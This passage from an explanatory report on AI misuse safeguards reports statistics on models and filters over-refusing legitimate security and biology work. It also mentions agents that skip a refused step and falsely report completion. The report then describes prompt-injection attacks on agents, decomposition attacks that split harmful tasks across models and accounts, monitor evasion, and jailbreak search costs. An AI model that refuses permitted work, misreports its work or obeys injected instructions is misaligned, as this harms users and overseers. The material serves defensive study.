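| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
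| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

The policies nearly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped only a handful of extra attacks. This result probably understates their value, because the benchmark does not adapt its attacks to CaMeL. An attacker who knew how CaMeL worked might plant a false account number for a payment already in the plan instead of issuing new orders. The policies are meant to stop this kind of attack.

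Newer models lose fewer tasks under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested teams of agents in which each agent ran CaMeL with no policies. Across five models, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. On 112 tasks involving industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

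Most of the losses came from having to plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected in a file, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its plan.

GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from this that good models no longer need such protection, because large adaptive tests have found successful attacks on every leading model they covered.

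Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison overstates how much these defences reduce what an agent can do. It assumes that an agent without them can act freely, but many products make such agents ask a person before each consequential action. The researchers therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the share was 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action and 35.5% for one that used labels and policies to decide when to ask. It was 50.1% for FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, and 59.1% for the researchers' own design, PRUDENTIA, in which the planner also knows the policies.

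PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once and let the agent do all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but the agent will also trust any hidden instruction the user missed in the email.

### Simpler rules for developers

Developers who don't want to build an interpreter can limit which permissions an agent has at once. Willison's "lethal trifecta" combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be tricked into sending the data to an attacker, so he advises users never to combine them. This advice is hard to follow for people who connect tools from different companies. One tool for GitHub, a website where programmers share code, had all three by itself, because it could read messages from strangers, open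 private files and publish changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the same idea. Within one session, an agent that acts without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes an agent makes. An assistant that can delete a user's files but can't send anything lacks one part of the trifecta, but could have all three of Meta's properties. For an email assistant, Meta suggests letting it read mail only from trusted senders, denying it access to real private data, or letting it send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The last option keeps most of the assistant's usefulness and is close to the recipient rule.

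Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from preset actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice through the user's prompt |
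| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Change the text of an email it sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, only yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
| Two models | One model plans and the other reads | Change the data that the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program uses, unless a policy blocks it |
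| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence steps taken before the deletion |

The right limits depend on the agent's job. A shop's chatbot may need only a few preset actions, but an email assistant limited in this way would be of little use.

### Writing policies and approving exceptions

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that writing and maintaining its policies is a burden. Willison worries about any system that asks ordinary users to think about security policies, since he finds them hard himself after two decades in application security. Some rules also don't fit CaMeL's format, because it checks one action at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that requires its agent to resolve every security incident or pass it to a specialist before finishing. Checking that rule requires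 examining the whole plan.

When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the system usually has to ask the user, who may approve it without reading the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

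In a direct test reported by the software vendor Hyrax, people testing Claude Code blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which replaces most manual approvals with a classifier, the default on several Claude Code plans. The classifier checks the agent's commands, so rewording the injection may not help an attacker much. But in testing it missed about one in nine dangerous commands, so it doesn't offer the guarantee that a permission limit can.

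A sandbox limits an agent more firmly by isolating it from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because developers must configure each new ability. The security company Sophos notes that sandboxing is optional in some agents, including OpenClaw, so users who keep the default settings may run them without it.

### Agents with broader jobs

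Policies work best when each action has a clear meaning. A command to send an email specifies a recipient, but an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen may only click at certain coordinates. The click could close a window, delete a file or open a malicious website, and the coordinates don't show which.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for computer-use agents by having the planner write a large program with branches for many possible screens. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Hidden instructions couldn't add new actions to the plan, but an attacker could still steer the agent by changing what it saw. For example, plans often include a step that closes cookie notices. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website.

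Agents that work together create another security gap, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second wrote a summary and a third sent it to a colleague on Slack. A hidden instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The third agent received it in a request from the second, so it trusted the instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers closed the gap by having agents send instructions and data to each other separately. After that, no attack in their AgentDojo tests succeeded, although an attacker could still influence which branch of a plan an agent followed.

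### False text and harmful users

Limits on actions don't stop an attacker from changing what people read. A malicious email can make an assistant give its user a false summary, or insert a false statement into a reply the user asked for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a message that tells the user's coworker to ignore a security alert. The coworker is a trusted recipient, so a rule that restricts recipients wouldn't block the message. An injection might also use invisible characters to hide private data in a legitimate reply to the attacker, and even a careful user could miss them.

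These defences also do little when the user's own request is harmful. Kolluri and colleagues say their system, like CaMeL and FIDES, assumes the user is trusted, so jailbreaks are outside its scope. If a fraudster asks an assistant to email 500 pensioners about a fake charity, the plan follows the request exactly. The fraudster also supplies the addresses, so the system labels them as trusted and sends the emails.

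Permissions can restrain a harmful user when someone else controls the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture shop whose customers might try to make its chatbot return other people's orders. The shop can prevent this by requiring customers to log in and giving the chatbot access only to their own orders. Permissions don't protect people such as pensioners from a fraudster who runs his own assistant, because the fraudster decides what it may do.

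## When the goal cannot be seen in a single request

When the attacker is the user, the developer has to judge the user's requests. The fifth premise, that blocking what attackers need does little harm to legitimate users, holds only if a safeguard can tell the two groups apart. Many requests are "dual use": defenders and attackers need the same help. Users can also lie about why they want it. An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, which researchers call decomposition.

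### The same request from defenders and attackers

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams protect live computer systems from professional hackers, so their questions to a chatbot during the contest have a legitimate purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 of these questions and found that models refused or deflected 12.2% of them.

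The three models dated from 2024, so the overall refusal rate is a poor guide to current models, but the pattern of refusals is more informative. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with making a system more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading system logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Defenders can't easily avoid these words because they have to discuss attacks to stop them.

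Defenders often have to carry out an attack too. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Some apparent flaws cannot be reached in practice. The request that got past Fable 5's filters read like ordinary bug-fixing and raised the same difficulty.

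Biologists have similar problems. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), 14 experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard. In one routine task, the user asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in work on antivenom. In one hazardous task, the user asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and examining the attached file reveals that it is a toxin.

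The researchers tested 16 combinations of models and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous tasks, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters rather than the models. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%. Systems that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more routine ones, which suggests they were reacting to alarming words more than to the biology.

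The test was designed to be hard for filters. The experts hid the hazards in data files and avoided obvious warning words, while many of the routine tasks contained such words. Wintermute and colleagues accept that a cautious developer might want to refuse some of the routine tasks. The results therefore don't show how often filters obstruct a typical biologist, but they show that a filter can burden researchers heavily and still miss real hazards.

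Better filters can reduce the burden on legitimate users. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a biosecurity filter that wrongly blocked only 1% of 300 harmless questions about proteins. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. Some of the burden evidently came from imprecise filters rather than from dual use itself.

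### Why explanations don't settle the matter

Honest users often respond to a refusal by explaining why they need the answer. But an attacker can easily make up the same explanation, as the hacker who told Gemini about a competition did. Relying on such explanations therefore helps attackers who lie, but if the model ignores them, honest users have no way to clear up a misunderstanding.

The models that Campbell and colleagues studied refused 21.8% of requests in which students said that they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed these statements from refused prompts, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be due to chance, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on a second try. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission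 with jailbreaks.

False explanations can also weaken a filter that otherwise works well. The biosecurity filter's detection rate fell to 92% when the testers presented harmful requests as legitimate research.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging requests by their technical content and disregarding stated intentions. They consider how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users would need it. Under such a policy, an attacker gains nothing by lying about their purpose. The policy still treats a defender and an attacker alike when they ask for the same thing, so the developer has to decide whether the help to defenders outweighs the harm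 from attackers.

### Rare attackers and false alarms

When attackers are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate filter flags are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 malicious ones but also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

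In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

| Malicious requests | Filter catches | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
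| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |

Catching every attacker would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about half. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for systems that detect network intruders.

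Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If the filter only withholds one answer, it wrongly blocks about one harmless request in a thousand, which may be acceptable if it helps stop a weapon. But if the developer closes the account or calls the police, ten of every eleven people it acts against are innocent.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an independent filter with the same accuracy examined the 1,095 flagged requests, it would flag about 90 malicious ones and only one harmless one. But both filters will probably flag a student's question about malicious software, because they process the same words. For dual-use requests, the second check needs information the first lacked, such as who the user is or what else they have asked.

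The average also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. If security professionals send 1% of all requests and receive all the false alarms, the filter blocks 10% of their requests. In *The safety penalty* (2026), David Bianco uses the title phrase to describe how restrictive models slow down teams responding to an attack. The harm may be even greater for automated defence. A person can reword a refused question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may skip the refused step and report that it has finished, leaving the system exposed.

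### Splitting a task into harmless parts

In the attacks described so far, each malicious request contained something harmful, even if it was hard to recognise. Decomposition splits a harmful goal into requests that are each harmless on their own. In January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people and dying himself. While planning the attack, he asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but he didn't ask it how to build a bomb.

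Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, began the experimental research on this problem. They observed that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but innocent part with an easy but malicious one. An attacker can give the innocent part to a leading model, which would refuse the whole task, and the malicious part to a weaker model that refuses very little.

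In one experiment, the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded on at most about 3% of the tasks alone, but together they succeeded on 43%. Another AI model judged the results, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the increase is large. Nobody had jailbroken Claude 3 Opus, and none of its answers broke its rules, so a filter that judged each answer perfectly would have let them all through.

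In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to detect such attacks. They first needed questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer, since an attacker gains nothing from splitting up an easy task. Only about 1% of 4,800 candidates passed all the checks, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on biology.

GPT-5 refused nearly all of these questions when the researchers asked them directly. The best ordinary jailbreak got correct answers to 19% of them, and decomposition got 51%. Against models that refused less, ordinary jailbreaks often worked as well as decomposition. Decomposition is therefore most useful against the models with the strongest refusals, as we would expect if attackers change technique when a developer blocks the old one.

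The researchers then tested how well a filter could recognise the parts of split tasks. They measured AUC, the chance that a filter gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A standard filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts. After training on examples of each, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

Detection improved when the defender kept a record of what each user had asked in earlier conversations. Keeping only the latest prompts didn't work well, because an attacker could push the suspicious ones out of the record by asking many innocent questions. The researchers instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a larger model read them together. AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. Attackers could still cause many false alarms by adding enough innocent questions.

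The timing of an alarm matters too. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe an agent that commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 of a conversation and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would disrupt much innocent work, and an alarm at message 71 would be too late. They tested 17 versions of a monitor in October 2026. The best ones distinguished harmful split tasks from harmless ones well (AUC 0.95), but all of them were poor at timing the alarm. The test also allowed monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, far more than most companies could tolerate.

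### Looking for patterns across accounts

An attacker who opens several accounts can evade a safeguard that tracks each user's prompts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind to test defences in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. One model planned a hacking task and passed small pieces to other agents, each of which saw only an ordinary engineering job. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor caught this attack only about 20% of the time, but it caught nearly every attack that split the task within one conversation.

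Their defence, published in May 2026, compares requests from all accounts as they arrive:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a score for suspiciousness.
2. The system turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from any account.
3. Each group keeps a record of its most suspicious requests.
4. If a new request looks suspicious enough, or the evidence in its group has built up, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block the new one.

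Few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. The system caught split attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor did. It also caught more of them, as the table shows for two amounts of harmless traffic.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
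| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The traffic was simulated, and attackers made up a far larger share of it than they probably do in reality. If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the system refused 1.5% of the harmless ones, it would block about 150 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The researchers also found that the system's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew very large. At these settings, its alarms are better suited to prompting a closer review than to justifying a ban.

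The researchers also had six people attack the system for two months. The attackers made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names and could see how the system scored and grouped their requests. They found that changing the vocabulary could scatter related requests among different groups, and that ambiguous requests stayed in the records too long and caused false alarms. The researchers revised the system to address both weaknesses.

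Unexpectedly, the system in the trial also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused versions of the same trick under different names. Changing accounts doesn't hide an attacker's habits. In 2025, Anthropic used similar evidence from separate sessions to uncover a spying campaign against about 30 targets. The attackers had divided the work into small tasks that looked defensive.

### When nobody can link the accounts

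*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) is much less optimistic about what a developer can do when an attacker uses accounts that can't be linked to each other. Suppose a developer receives requests for three pieces of a harmful program, each from a different account. The accounts may belong to three strangers with innocent projects, or to one person who will privately put the pieces together. If everything the developer sees is the same in both cases, any rule will treat them the same way. A more intelligent filter doesn't help, because it still has no information about where the answers go.

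The developer can still block a piece whenever anyone asks for it, at the expense of other users. Suppose that for every attack, *d* ordinary users ask for the piece in least demand. If the attacker has only one try and the defender can't tell the requests apart, then the lowest success rate the defender can achieve is

attacker's chance of success = 1 − *B* ÷ *d*

where *B* is the average number of ordinary requests that the defender blocks per attack. If *d* is 20, halving the attacker's chance means turning away ten honest users, and stopping the attack every time means turning away all 20.

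The defender does better if honest users have long-standing accounts and the attacker has a new one. In one calculation, blocking certain requests from unfamiliar accounts stopped every attack while refusing only 0.8% of harmless requests for the same pieces. When the honest users' accounts were also new, the share of harmless requests refused rose to 17.5%. Even the better result assumes the attacker gets only one try, because an attacker who can keep returning learns which requests and accounts get through.

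The researchers tested ten defences on 91 programming tasks, including a version of the monitor that compares accounts. Each defence could refuse at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of other traffic. None reliably stopped the attacks within these limits. When many ordinary users wanted the same pieces and the tasks were of a new kind, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first try and every time by the second.

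The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. The monitor works when an attacker's requests resemble one another more than they resemble ordinary traffic, and the later paper assumes that they don't. Sun and colleagues built their tasks and harmless requests artificially, so their results don't show how often real attacks are this well hidden. Defenders have a better chance when honest users rarely send requests like the attacker's. When the harmless requests were reduced to about one for each of the attacker's, one defence held the attacker to a 40% success rate on the first try, although this rose to 84% with five tries.

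### Identity checks, longer records and human review

If the missing fact is who is behind each account, a developer can try to find out. Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts, and charging for accounts makes it more expensive. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the most successful attackers used a new identity for every request. At $20 per account, a 50-request attack of this kind costs $1,000, while an honest user pays only once. Obtaining identities then becomes a step that all such attacks share. The protection lasts only as long as attackers can't buy or steal verified accounts cheaply.

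In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes what such checks look like to an honest user. The engineer asked Claude Code to find easy security improvements in a product they were building. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. To apply for an exemption from the safeguard, the engineer would have had to send an identity document, wait several working days and give up any exemption from having their data stored.

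This is one angry customer's account, but the same conditions would be harder for someone with no accepted document. Verification doesn't always end the refusals. Researchers in the verified access programmes told InternetUA that the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal another. Some security teams have moved to open models they run themselves, which puts their use beyond monitoring.

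Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials among the possible remedies. In principle, such a credential could prove to a developer that someone has only one account without revealing their name. It would help with decomposition but not with dual use, because it wouldn't show whether the person was a security tester or a thief.

Longer records help against attackers who would otherwise wait until the evidence is deleted. With Anthropic's 30-day limit for Fable 5, someone who asked for one piece every six weeks would never have two on record at once. But a longer record exposes more private conversations if a thief or a government gets hold of it. Keeping only each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, as in the 2025 benchmark, would reduce the exposure, but those 30 might include a novelist's research or a patient's questions about poisons.

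Human reviewers can consider context that a filter misses, but having them review every flag is impractical when attacks are rare. A service with ten million requests a day and the filter in the earlier example would produce almost 11,000 flags a day. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 46 people working full time, who would mostly be reading innocent users' conversations. It makes more sense to reserve human review for groups of related requests and for decisions such as closing an account. Reviewers also need a way to ask users for evidence of their purpose.

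### Which goals leave a trace

The table gives a rough assessment of where a developer could expect to see four kinds of goal.

| Goal | In one request | Across one account | Across accounts nobody can link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a nerve agent | Usually | Usually | Sometimes, because few honest users need the specialist parts |
| A large fraud campaign | Rarely | Often, from the number of similar messages | Only if the messages resemble one another |
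| Breaking into a company's network | Sometimes | Often, but it may look like an authorised test | Rarely, if each part is ordinary engineering |
| A single attack planned with everyday facts | Almost never | Rarely | Almost never |

The fifth premise is therefore most plausible for the nerve agent, and fairly plausible for fraud if the safeguard looks at whole accounts. It fails for everyday facts because a developer would have to refuse huge numbers of ordinary questions to stop one attacker.

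Hacking is the hardest case to classify, because even a complete record may not show whether the network's owner has given permission. A developer could ask for proof of permission before its model attacks a system, which would be more informative than proof of the user's identity. This would be practical for a planned test of a company's network, but much less so for a programmer who wants to know whether a few lines of code are safe.

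## When attackers move to another model

A developer can block attackers only on its own service, even if it can recognise every one of them there. The sixth premise, that the attacker cannot get the same thing elsewhere, depends on how well other companies guard their models and on which models anyone can download.

### A campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, including hostile comments on social media and complaints to politicians from fake email accounts. ChatGPT refused. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the user returned to ChatGPT a few weeks later to update a status report. The report indicated that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with Chinese models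 running on the group's own computers. OpenAI traced hashtags from it to posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv.

The refusal may have hindered the group very little. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and its own locally run AI models. It also notes that AI-written content did not seem to determine how well the scams and influence campaigns it studied performed. The popularity of the accounts that posted the material mattered more. A group like this can probably replace ChatGPT with a weaker model and lose little of its audience.

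This is only one case, and the attacker was more committed than most. A lone fraudster might have given up, as many burglars do. But OpenAI learned of the switch only because the user kept bringing other work to ChatGPT. A company wouldn't see the switch if a user moved everything to another model, so companies' misuse reports probably undercount switching.

### The price of breaking four models

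Timm and colleagues measured how much an attacker could gain by trying several companies' models. In June and July 2026, they ran the same 1,500 jailbreaks against four leading models. They adapted 67 building blocks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encodings, mostly from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500.

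The researchers first tested each jailbreak on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 more, and then on the full set of 72. They counted it as universal if it succeeded on three-quarters of the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
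|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The average cost is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak has to try candidates in turn and then confirm that the best one works reliably. Timm and colleagues estimate that this costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain.

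Those ranges leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. None of the expert's combinations was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 either, although ten were for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Someone whom Fable 5 refused could therefore have turned to another model and cheaply obtained help with chemical weapons or hacking, but would have had more trouble getting help with biological weapons.

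The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of this particular search, not of breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by any method. The search used only fixed jailbreaks, not adaptive attacks, which can work better against well-guarded models. All the costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software.

Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how useful they would be. Their automated graders missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than reported. These errors are much too small to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

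FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker who is refused will probably try several models, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest ones within reach. The tests found weaker models but did not measure how many attackers look for them. The building blocks of some successful jailbreaks took only about fifteen minutes of searching to find, so even a fairly casual attacker might succeed.

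Newer models also differ, though perhaps by less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, it was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, and 6.2% and 2.9% on biological weapons. In a public contest with 24 models that month, the rate ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 6% chance of success against the most resistant model and a 91% chance against the least resistant. These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's results, because one success is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

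### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models usually have much weaker protection than the four hosted models in FAR.AI's comparison. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Retraining can remove any remaining refusals, so an attacker's main concern is what the model can do.

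In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months.

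The open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

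AISI tested only a few simulated networks, and none had active defenders. The results also don't cover biology or chemistry. They don't show whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking abilities rose sharply in April 2026.

Attackers are already using open models. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to companies' hosted models. Their customers still face the model's content filters, but they avoid any identity check that the developer runs on the account holder.

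The NCSC's account suggests that these attackers did not need the best models, because none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The sixth premise therefore looks false for routine hacking. The account doesn't show that safeguards drove the attackers away from better models. They may have chosen open models from the start because the models were cheap.

### Time for defenders

Safeguards on the best closed models can still be useful even if they only delay attackers. Defenders can use those models to find and fix software flaws before attackers get similar abilities from models without safeguards. Software companies do seem to be fixing more flaws. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC says that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, a widely used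 operating system, fixed more than a thousand in its core software in one month.

The length of the delay matters because people install fixes slowly. Suppose that every two months, half of the computers that still have a flaw receive the fix. After four months, 25% remain exposed, and after eight months, about 6% do. Halving the delay from eight months to four therefore leaves attackers with four times as many targets.

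The delay seems to be getting shorter. AISI's earlier tests, on open models released between January and September 2025, found a delay of 6 to 10 months. The two ranges overlap, and the newer one comes from only two models, so this is modest evidence of a trend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used outside data on general ability, also found that the gap had narrowed over two years, to between 4 and 8 months.

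Open models may be catching up partly by learning from closed ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first observed in early July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce while working on a task. Other developers can use this reasoning to reproduce a model's abilities. A company that guards its model against hackers but not against copying may therefore help open models catch up sooner.

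AISI's July estimate may already be out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built by 1 December. A jump like this can widen the gap for a while, but the open models that eventually catch up will be more dangerous as a result.

Defenders may also use the time poorly. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), NCSC official Dave Chismon warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A few months is enough to repair many software flaws, but probably not to develop and stockpile a vaccine. Safeguards against phishing can gain little time now, because open models can already write convincing emails.

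### What a safeguard achieves after attackers move

A safeguard's net reduction in harm is the harm it prevents on one model minus the harm done by attackers who move to another. Suppose a safeguard blocks 100 attackers, each of whom would have done $10,000 more damage with the model than without AI. It prevents $1 million of damage on that model. If 60 of the attackers move to a second model that helps them half as much, they do 60 × $5,000, or $300,000, of damage with it. The net reduction is $700,000. If the safeguard also costs legitimate users $200,000 in lost work, the overall benefit is $500,000.

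Leaving aside the cost to legitimate users,

share of harm prevented = 1 − *m* × *h*

where *m* is the share of blocked attackers who move and *h* is how much the second model helps them, as a fraction of the help they would have had from the first. The table uses invented figures for four kinds of attacker.

| Attackers | Share who move | Help from second model | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
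| Casual fraudsters who want phishing emails | 30% | 90% | 73% |
| An organised fraud ring that wants the same emails | 90% | 90% | 19% |
| Hackers looking for unknown software flaws | 90% | 50% | 55% |
| People trying to build a biological weapon | 90% | 20% | 82% |

A safeguard can therefore prevent a lot of harm even if nearly everyone it blocks moves to another model, provided that model is much worse for their purpose. The benefit shrinks as other models improve. If an open model caught up with the hackers' first choice after five months, *h* would rise to 100% and the safeguard would prevent only 10% of the harm from then on.

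Moving can also increase harm, because nobody can monitor a model on an attacker's own computer. If the second model is just as capable and attackers who use it are less likely to be caught, they might do 20% more damage on average. With *h* at 120% and 90% of attackers moving, total harm would rise by 8%. OpenAI might never have learned of the campaign against Takaichi if the user had stopped using ChatGPT after the refusal. For some less serious requests, it may be better to watch an account for a while than to drive its owner to another model.

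### Standards, warnings and laws

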